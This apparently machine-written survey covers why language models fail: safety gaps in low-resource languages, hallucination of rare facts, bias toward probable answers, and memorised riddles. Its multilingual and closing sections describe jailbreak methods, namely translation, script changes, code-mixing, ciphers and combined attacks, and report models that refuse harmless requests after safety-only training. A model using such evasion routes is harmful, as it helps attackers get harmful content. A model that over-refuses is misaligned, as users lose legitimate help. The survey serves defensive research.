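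The researchers also raised the score to test whether a low score causes missing refusals or only accompanies them. Since *v* has length 1, adding *λv* to an activation raises its score by exactly *λ*. In the example, adding 2.5 to each low-resource score lifts all the harmful prompts above 6 and leaves the harmless ones below it. In the real models, adding *λv* restored many refusals. Prompts in low-resource languages needed a larger *λ* than those in high-resource languages to reach their highest refusal rate.

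Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found similar evidence in a larger model, Sarvam-30B, which was built for Indian languages. In its eleventh layer, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Changing the activations along that direction changed whether the model refused. Different components produced the refusal later, while the model was generating its reply. One part of the attention mechanism suppressed refusals, and weakening it restored them with few side effects. Sarvam's developers trained the model on Indian languages, so this result is weak evidence about languages that are rare in a model's training data.

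### Evidence of a weak or missing signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker links to English in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then wrote a second version of each, adapted to local culture. For each language, the team calculated the difference *r* between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

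retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_language) / (*r*_English · *r*_English).

In the sixteenth layer of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the share was below 10 percent for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative for six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent. Adapting the questions to local culture left *r* almost unchanged in every language, so an unfamiliar setting doesn't explain the weak link.

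Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested whether an English refusal direction could restore refusals in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut these rates to 1, 41 and 43 percent. The model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped much more in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian, which is close to Russian.

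### Script, mixed languages and translation style

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) show in *Minionese*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the form of a prompt matters as well as its language. They started with 385 harmful English prompts and made a harmless partner for each by replacing the harmful phrase while keeping the length and sentence structure. They then produced four versions of every pair in 18 languages: a plain translation, an English sentence with only the critical phrase translated, a translation written in a different script, and a translation passed back and forth through a translation program. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

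With plain translation, the share of harmful prompts that Llama did not refuse rose from about 8 percent in high-resource languages to more than 70 percent in the two lower groups. Repeated translation usually raised the share further in the middle groups. For Korean prompts on Aya, it rose from 14 to 51 percent.

Changing the script had opposite effects in different languages. Aya failed to refuse 98 percent of requests in Korean written in Latin letters, and Llama failed to refuse 99 percent. The rate was zero for French, and also for Yoruba on Aya and Qwen. Results were more consistent for requests that mixed English with another language. Aya failed to refuse 62 percent of those mixed with Yoruba and 42 percent of those mixed with Guarani, and Llama's rates were somewhat higher.

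These are rates of non-refusal, and some of the replies may have been useless. The researchers discarded replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but they did not check whether the rest answered the question. This matters most for the changed scripts, where they found that the signal for harm had largely disappeared. A model that can't work out what a romanised Korean sentence means is unlikely to refuse it or give a useful answer.

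Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations for plain translations in each language. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, it could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even where the model often failed to refuse. This matches the threshold account. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers, so the signal was missing there.

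### What would reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In the two-number example, the English difference is (3, 4). Suppose the difference in another language is (2, −1). The retained share is then (6 − 4) / 25, or 8 percent, and the average harmful prompt scores only 0.4 more than the average harmless one. If scores vary very little within each group, almost every harmful prompt will still score higher than every harmless one, so the AUC can be high even when the retained share is small.

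A negative share is harder to explain this way, because it means harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative shares for Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5, while Aziz and colleagues found useful separation in both languages in a model from the same series. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and one took its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results. Oppong's team also didn't change the activations, so its results can't show what causes a refusal.

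The choice of harmless prompts probably matters even more. Those in the Aziz study are ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe or a summary, and a model can tell them from a request for a weapon by topic or wording alone. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the comparison with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a stuck computer process. They trained a classifier on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to nine other languages. The table gives the AUC for five of them and for English:

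| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B showed a similar pattern. The prompts were machine translations, and a poor translation could blur the distinction between a harmful prompt and its look-alike. But translation quality can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu and Vietnamese versions were about equally close to the originals, yet Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese only 0.019. Languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces also tended to lose more, but nine languages are too few to separate that effect from a general shortage of training text.

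These results suggest that the reason models answer harmful requests depends on the language. In languages with a moderate amount of text, the models mostly detect the harm but don't refuse. In languages with the least text, the harm signal can distinguish a bomb recipe from a soup recipe, but not from a question about how bombs are defused. Lowering the refusal threshold in those languages would block many harmless requests. In the earlier example, if harmless look-alike prompts scored 3, 4 and 6 in the low-resource language, no threshold would separate them from harmful prompts that score 4, 5 and 7.

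A more conclusive study would apply both measures to the same models, using harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes written by native speakers. It would then raise the scores and check whether refusals increased only for the harmful prompts.

Sometimes the model doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2 percent of requests in English, but 10.0 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3 percent in English to 52.7 percent in those languages. Refusals stayed near 25 percent, while failed or unusable answers rose from 8.2 to 22.0 percent.

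### Recalibrating with 32 examples of each type

Aziz and colleagues used their finding to build a repair that leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. It scores each prompt on directions from all ten high-resource languages instead of a single pooled one.
2. It trains a small classifier on these scores, using prompts from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language, and sets a threshold.
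3. When the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, the method adds the pooled direction *v* to the activation, with enough strength to bring the score into the range of harmful prompts in high-resource languages. It also adjusts prompts that the classifier labels harmless, to limit over-refusal.

They judge the result by selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. A model that refused everything would score zero. The table compares the method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier ways of steering activations, after the team had adapted both to the same examples. The figures are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages:

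| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

CAST and AdaSteer are weak baselines because both left the models less selective than they were without any repair. The unmodified models are a more useful comparison, and the gain over them is about 20 points. Llama needed the examples from the target language. Its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 when the classifier had only high-resource data, but rose to 41.5 with the 64 extra prompts in the target language.

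The models still did not refuse a third of the harmful prompts. For Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled nearly all of these as harmless, and a better classifier could catch them. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of them as harmful, but the model did not refuse them even after the method had raised their scores. In Amharic, this happened with 52 percent of all harmful prompts given to Qwen. A shifted threshold can't be the only problem in that case, although some of these replies may have been gibberish.

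The method also did well on Indonesian prompts that native speakers had written or edited. Across formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, it raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 6.0 to 68.1 percent for Qwen, 14.9 to 88.7 percent for Gemma and 16.2 to 60.4 percent for Llama. It was weaker on prompts about locally sensitive subjects. The classifier missed only about 3 percent of these, but even after the adjustment, Llama failed to refuse half of them and Qwen 39 percent.

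The tests do not rule out two possible side effects. All the harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the repaired models could refuse well over 12.7 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Reported accuracy on Global-MMLU did not suffer, but the unmodified models had little accuracy to lose, scoring only 23 to 35 percent in the four languages tested, where guessing gives 25. The repair requires access to a model's activations, so developers and users of open models can apply it, but customers of a closed model cannot.

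### Safety training in more languages

Developers can instead extend safety training itself to more languages. One method, MPO, trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in its best-aligned language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compares it with a method that needs no further training and calculates a small change to the parameters directly. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, and the table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts in six of the eight languages tested:

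| Language | Before | After MPO | After the direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai | 69 | 23 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 70 | 38 |
| Japanese | 149 | 78 | 81 |
| Bengali | 179 | 152 | 144 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 135 | 115 |

Both methods helped in most languages, but they helped little in Bengali, where the model was least safe to begin with, and made results worse in Hebrew. The model is very small, so the effects may not be the same size in larger models.

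The quality of the training examples matters too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one, 40,000 carefully filtered examples in Hindi worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another, researchers trained open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because the models also learned from replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. Removing those replies reduced the increase.

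Training for safety alone can also produce a model that refuses almost everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) demonstrates this, though not in a multilingual test. When the only reward was a safety filter's approval, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on test prompts rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. With a reward that also valued helpfulness and penalised refusals, it refused 5.3 percent, and a judge model rated 86.5 percent of its replies safe, up from 47.5 percent before training. It had learned to answer many harmful prompts safely without refusing them.

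### Filters in more languages

A separate safety filter doesn't depend on the main model's refusals, but it also has to work in the language of the request. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced a filter trained on 1.91 million conversations in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English account for almost half of its safety training examples, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up 5.6 percent. For those languages, the filter has to rely on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in earlier training.

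Qwen compared the two filters on toxic prompts using F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 92.1 in English, 75.3 in Indonesian and an average of 83.9 in 30 less common languages. PolyGuard scored 91.2, 74.6 and 78.6. Qwen3Guard can also label a prompt "controversial", and these scores count that label as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the English score to 74.8 and the average for the 30 languages to 43.9, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms loses much more protection in those languages than in English.

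The filters have more trouble with text that native speakers wrote for their own language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested both on hateful statements that contain no slurs, and on harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence quoting an insult in order to condemn it. The table gives percentages for three of the 11 languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
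|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

PolyGuard catches more hate largely because it flags more statements of every kind, including harmless ones. Qwen3Guard flags fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language tested, but only because it flags little Hindi text at all. Judged by false alarms alone, Hindi would look like its best language. Native speakers separated hateful from harmless statements well in both Arabic and Hindi, so the statements themselves were not ambiguous.

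The test is somewhat unfair to the filters because their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts about social groups. The researchers also have ties to a company that sells moderation systems. However, none of the 11 languages is low-resource, so the results probably understate the problem for languages such as Amharic or Khmer.

Local data can improve a filter. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore whose training data includes examples in Singlish, the local variety of English mixed with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters on 17 tests, and adding crudely translated training data made it worse. For most low-resource languages, nobody has collected such local data. Another study in the review found that translating text into English and using an English classifier usually worked better in those languages than a multilingual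 classifier, although this can miss harm that depends on local slang or references.

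## Rare facts, unlikely answers and altered versions of familiar problems

English has more training text than any other language, but that text covers the world unevenly. Many pages mention Einstein, while a village doctor may appear in a single obituary. A model can therefore fail on a plainly worded English question for much the same reason that it fails in Khmer, a lack of relevant training text. It can also fail when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, or when a question closely resembles a famous one with a different answer. The best-known demonstrations used models now several generations old, and newer models have overcome some of these failures.

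### How often a fact appears in training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

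The count is rough. When the team checked 300 of these documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. It still predicts accuracy better than simpler counts do. For facts with fewer than five matching documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer didn't predict accuracy at all.

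Two results count against the explanation that rare questions are simply harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both did about equally badly on questions that had few, because the first model had not learned those facts either.

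A year later, *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported the same pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 2, whose accuracy fell steadily as subjects became more obscure. An obscure fact can consist entirely of familiar words, unlike a glitch token, which the model has hardly seen.

Collecting more web text may not help much, because different collections cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five English collections and found that a fact common in one was nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. They also estimated that a model like BLOOM would need from one quadrillion to more than one quintillion parameters to answer rare questions well. The estimate assumed that developers would keep training models as they had trained BLOOM. Models of that period learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1.

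### Facts seen once and facts never seen

When a model hasn't learned a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer, which researchers call a hallucination, instead of "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. Their main example is birthdays, because a person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them.

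Suppose the training text contains ten statements of someone's birthday: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people nobody has heard of. Two of the ten statements concern a person who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates how much a sample has missed. If the next question comes from the same source as the statements, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that it concerns somebody new. (Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the method is the same for a billion.)

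The model may well remember the two people it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw. For each of those others, it has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, imitates its training text. Because that text gives dates, the model gives one too, and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability, the error rate of a base model on such facts is at least

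*s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 0.2, *W* = 364, *δ* = 0 and a billion statements, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.005, or 19 percent. With a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum drops to about 8 percent. For yes-or-no questions *W* is 1, which makes the minimum negative and therefore uninformative.

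The result applies only to facts that follow no pattern, so it doesn't cover a question whose answer the model can partly infer, such as the nationality of someone with a Finnish name. It also requires that questions about a subject come up as often as the training text mentions it. Finally, the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text does, and that would tend to raise the model's error rate.

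The most important condition is calibration. A model is well calibrated in this sense if the answers it rates as highly probable make up, in total, the share of the text that it predicts. Pretraining pushes the mismatch, *δ*, towards zero because reducing it improves the model's predictions. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very badly and have a large *δ*. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar minimum, but its theorem did not allow for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

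### Why finished models still guess

The theorem doesn't explain why finished products still guess, since later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way researchers score tests. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing.

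They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a model with probability *p* of being right has an average score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. The model that is 30 percent sure would have an expected loss of six points. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but the paper doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of scoring. Developers can also penalise wrong guesses in their own training, whatever the public tests reward.

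At least one prominent test already penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from an independent testing firm, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, which considers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

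wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to the other 9 percent. Wrong answers thus made up about 57 percent of the responses that weren't correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on this measure, 4 percent.

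So the model that knows most is far from the most cautious, and which is preferable depends on the cost of an error. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that knows much less but guesses on only 4 percent of the questions it misses:

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partial or no answer | 9 | 48 |
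| Score if an error costs 1 point | 67 | 48 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −29 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is better than the cautious model for somebody who can easily check the answers, but worse for somebody who can't. The last row is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, because it might answer fewer questions if the instructions stated the heavier penalty.

A low hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier edition of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. In the same edition, Claude Fable 5.1 had 67 percent accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies that it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about 73 percent of the questions it didn't get right. The newer Fable seems to guess less, although the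 two editions use different questions.

The definition of the rate matters just as much. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2 to 2 percent on the day of release. Readers can't compare either figure with Artificial Analysis's. The same Fable 5.2 results could be reported as 12 percent of all questions or 57 percent of missed ones.

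Overall progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The rise to 67 probably understates the improvement, because the current edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores. The published results don't sort questions by how often the facts appear in training text, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error comes from rarity.

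### When the right answer is an improbable sentence

Some tasks require only a rule and no knowledge of facts. In one simple cipher, the writer moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. The rule is equally easy to apply to every sentence, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was a very improbable one. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, its accuracy was 97 percent for ordinary answers and 53 percent for very improbable ones.

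The researchers made the improbable sentences from news sentences. A language model first replaced some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The researchers then shuffled all but the first and last words. GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of a sample of single-token words correctly, so an inability to spell tokens doesn't explain the errors.

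McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how common such text is in general. If the model had learned the rule perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong output, so the second would make no difference. If the model has learned the rule only approximately, the first factor is slightly above zero for some wrong outputs, and a common wrong sentence can then score higher than a rare correct one.

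Counting letters works the same way. Given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that appears more often in text. Suppose its count favoured 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 was five times as common. The product would then favour 30 by five to three. (These odds are invented, and the theory doesn't require the network to calculate them explicitly.)

The task itself can also be rare. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

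McCoy and colleagues claimed that unlikely answers are harder for models, not impossible. The prompts in these tests asked for the answer directly, but in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), strong models became much better at the cipher when the prompt told them to decode it one letter at a time.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, wrote out its reasoning without such instructions. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on it. Rare versions of tasks were mostly no longer a problem. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the usual first letter. The gap between common and rare versions reappeared only in harder tests, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into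 reverse alphabetical order.

o1-preview still did worse when the answer was improbable. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Because the reasoning is text, the model may drift towards common wording while producing it. Or the model may choose among several lines of reasoning by picking the one with the more plausible answer.

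These results are now out of date. Current models are also first trained to predict the next token, so the same bias may still exist, but a figure from 2024 can't show whether it still causes many errors.

### Maths problems with new numbers

Memorising an answer can also lead a model to assign it too high a probability. Researchers test for this by changing a detail in a familiar problem. The best-known such test is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turns problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths questions, into templates with gaps for names and numbers.

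In one version of a templated word problem, a cook can peel 6 onions a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes, so peeling and sautéing 90 takes 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. In another version, the cook peels 12 a minute, sautés 20 in 7 minutes and has 180 to prepare, which takes 180/12 + (180/20) × 7 = 78 minutes. The method is the same, so a model that solves one version by reasoning should also solve the other.

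The models tested in 2024 scored lower when the numbers in a problem changed, while changing only the names had a smaller effect. All of them also did significantly worse when the problem included an extra clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

If a model does worse on a familiar problem when the numbers are changed, it may have memorized the original, but the new arithmetic may also be harder. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, give some support to the harder-arithmetic explanation. They ranked versions of the same problem by difficulty. On one problem they examined closely, a model's answers to moderately difficult versions usually contained small arithmetic mistakes. Severe reasoning failures appeared mostly in the most difficult versions.

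The main criticism of tests that use altered versions of familiar problems is that they are too easy. Most studies choose versions at random and may miss the ones that cause failures. Mondorf and colleagues search for those versions. Their program collects a model's correct answers to one template and averages the activations for each answer. It then measures how far the activations for a new answer lie from that group, since answers farther away are more often wrong. The program changes what fills one gap in the template at a time and keeps the versions with the largest distance. It found sets of problems on which scores fell up to five times as much as on randomly chosen ones.

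Average and worst-case performance differ here, as they do for harmful prompts. A student doing ordinary homework will rarely encounter the combination of numbers that a model handles worst, but someone who relies on a model for thousands of calculations may eventually encounter it. The models in this study were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

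### Riddles without the trick

Altered riddles test more directly for memorised answers, because they need hardly any calculation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 new versions with different answers. Eleven models released by May 2025 solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the standard solution.

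In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles, each paired with an altered version. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models gave an acceptable answer to 84.9 percent of the originals and 50.7 percent of the altered riddles. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered riddles.

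To see which riddles the models had memorised, the team gave them the first 40 percent of each original and asked for the rest. The table shows five of the nine models, with figures in percent:

| Model | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals completed nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
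| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is good evidence that memorisation causes some of the errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones, so a model can memorise the famous answer and still avoid giving it when it doesn't apply.

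The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the people had no time limit, while none of the models used extended reasoning and the prompt asked them for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some answers are also debatable. The answer key gives 25 December as the end of Christmas, although in one tradition the season lasts until January. When the researchers found riddles with several valid answers, they accepted more answers, and the overall result stayed the same.

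Another objection is that the models may be reasonably guessing what the user wants. People seldom ask how something is possible when it obviously is, so a question that looks like a well-known riddle may be a misremembered copy of it. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the model is still responding to the question's appearance instead of its content. Whichever explanation is right, the answer is wrong for a user who meant the question literally.

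### The newest scores

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the leading models, and scores on trick questions have risen quickly. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with misleading details. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7 percent. An older version of SimpleBench's own leaderboard ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 76.4 percent. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9 percent, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The website Tabbit gives later scores of 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

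Both scores are slightly above the human average of 83.7 percent, but that average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. The questions also aren't altered copies of famous ones, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would pass the riddle test.

The newest models clearly do more than repeat known solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-open problems, whose solutions it could not have memorised. Such a model may still give the standard answer to an altered riddle, because the familiar wording suggests it.

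### What search, longer reasoning and code repair

Search helps most with rare facts, since the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. Giving the models three paragraphs found by a simple keyword search also closed most of the gap between rare and common facts. However, the search program did slightly worse on rare facts, and it can't find information that isn't online.

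Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing under the usual scoring. Search could even make things worse for an altered riddle by returning the original with its famous answer.

Longer reasoning helps when a model has the information but uses it incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Longer reasoning can't produce the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training text, though it may help a model notice that it doesn't know. On altered puzzles, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompts for structured reasoning reliably improved the answers, but models still did worse than on the original puzzles. That result is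 also for models from May 2025 or earlier.

Code is the most reliable fix for tasks with an exact rule, and McCoy and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a possible solution for improbable answers. A short program can move letters back 12 places as accurately as 13, however unlikely the resulting sentence is. But the model still has to write the right program. If it confuses the onion problem with a version it has memorized, the program will solve the memorized version instead.

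## Malicious prompts to text models: why openings remain after safety training

Most users run into a model's weaknesses by accident, but an attacker searches for them and can keep trying. Some attacks that worked in 2023 now rarely succeed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) made about 47,000 attempts on each of two Claude models, disguising harmful requests in fixed ways such as ciphers, and at most 0.17 percent produced harmful answers. Attacks that adapt to the model's refusals still worked on roughly 5 to 9 percent of requests. Researchers trace the remaining openings to what training rewards, which inputs safety training covers, and which part of an answer safety training changes.

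### Competing goals and uncovered inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the first two explanations. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a single network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can add harmless-looking rules for the form of the answer, which a refusal would break. The first two goals then conflict with the third.

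To check that the conflict, and not just the extra text, helped the attacks succeed, the researchers compared each attack with a near-copy that left room for a refusal. On 32 harmful prompts, one attack made GPT-4 comply 7 times, while its near-copy did so twice. Another attack worked 8 times and its near-copy never did. The numbers are small, but both attacks worked more often than their near-copies.

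Their other explanation, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore understand a prompt in a form in which it never learned to refuse, such as a low-resource language or an encoding. GPT-4's greater capability made it easier to attack with one encoding. It answered 11 of the 32 encoded requests, whereas the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one because it failed to understand nearly all the others.

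Attacks that combined methods worked best. For each of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 attacks got GPT-4 to answer, and the same was true of Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training did not stop other kinds of attack. It also seems to have caused some over-refusal, since the model refused a harmless question asked in the same style.

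Wei and colleagues argue that making a model larger does not by itself fix either problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective and a larger model can process more kinds of input. Their evidence for the theory is indirect, since they could not inspect how the companies had trained these models. Franco's results suggest that developers can close the second kind of opening once they know about it. The theory predicts trouble mainly when a model gains an ability that its safety training does not yet cover.

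### The first words of an answer

A third explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96 percent of harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers started the answers of the Llama version without safety training with a refusal phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to as little as 2.1 percent. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes only the start of an answer.

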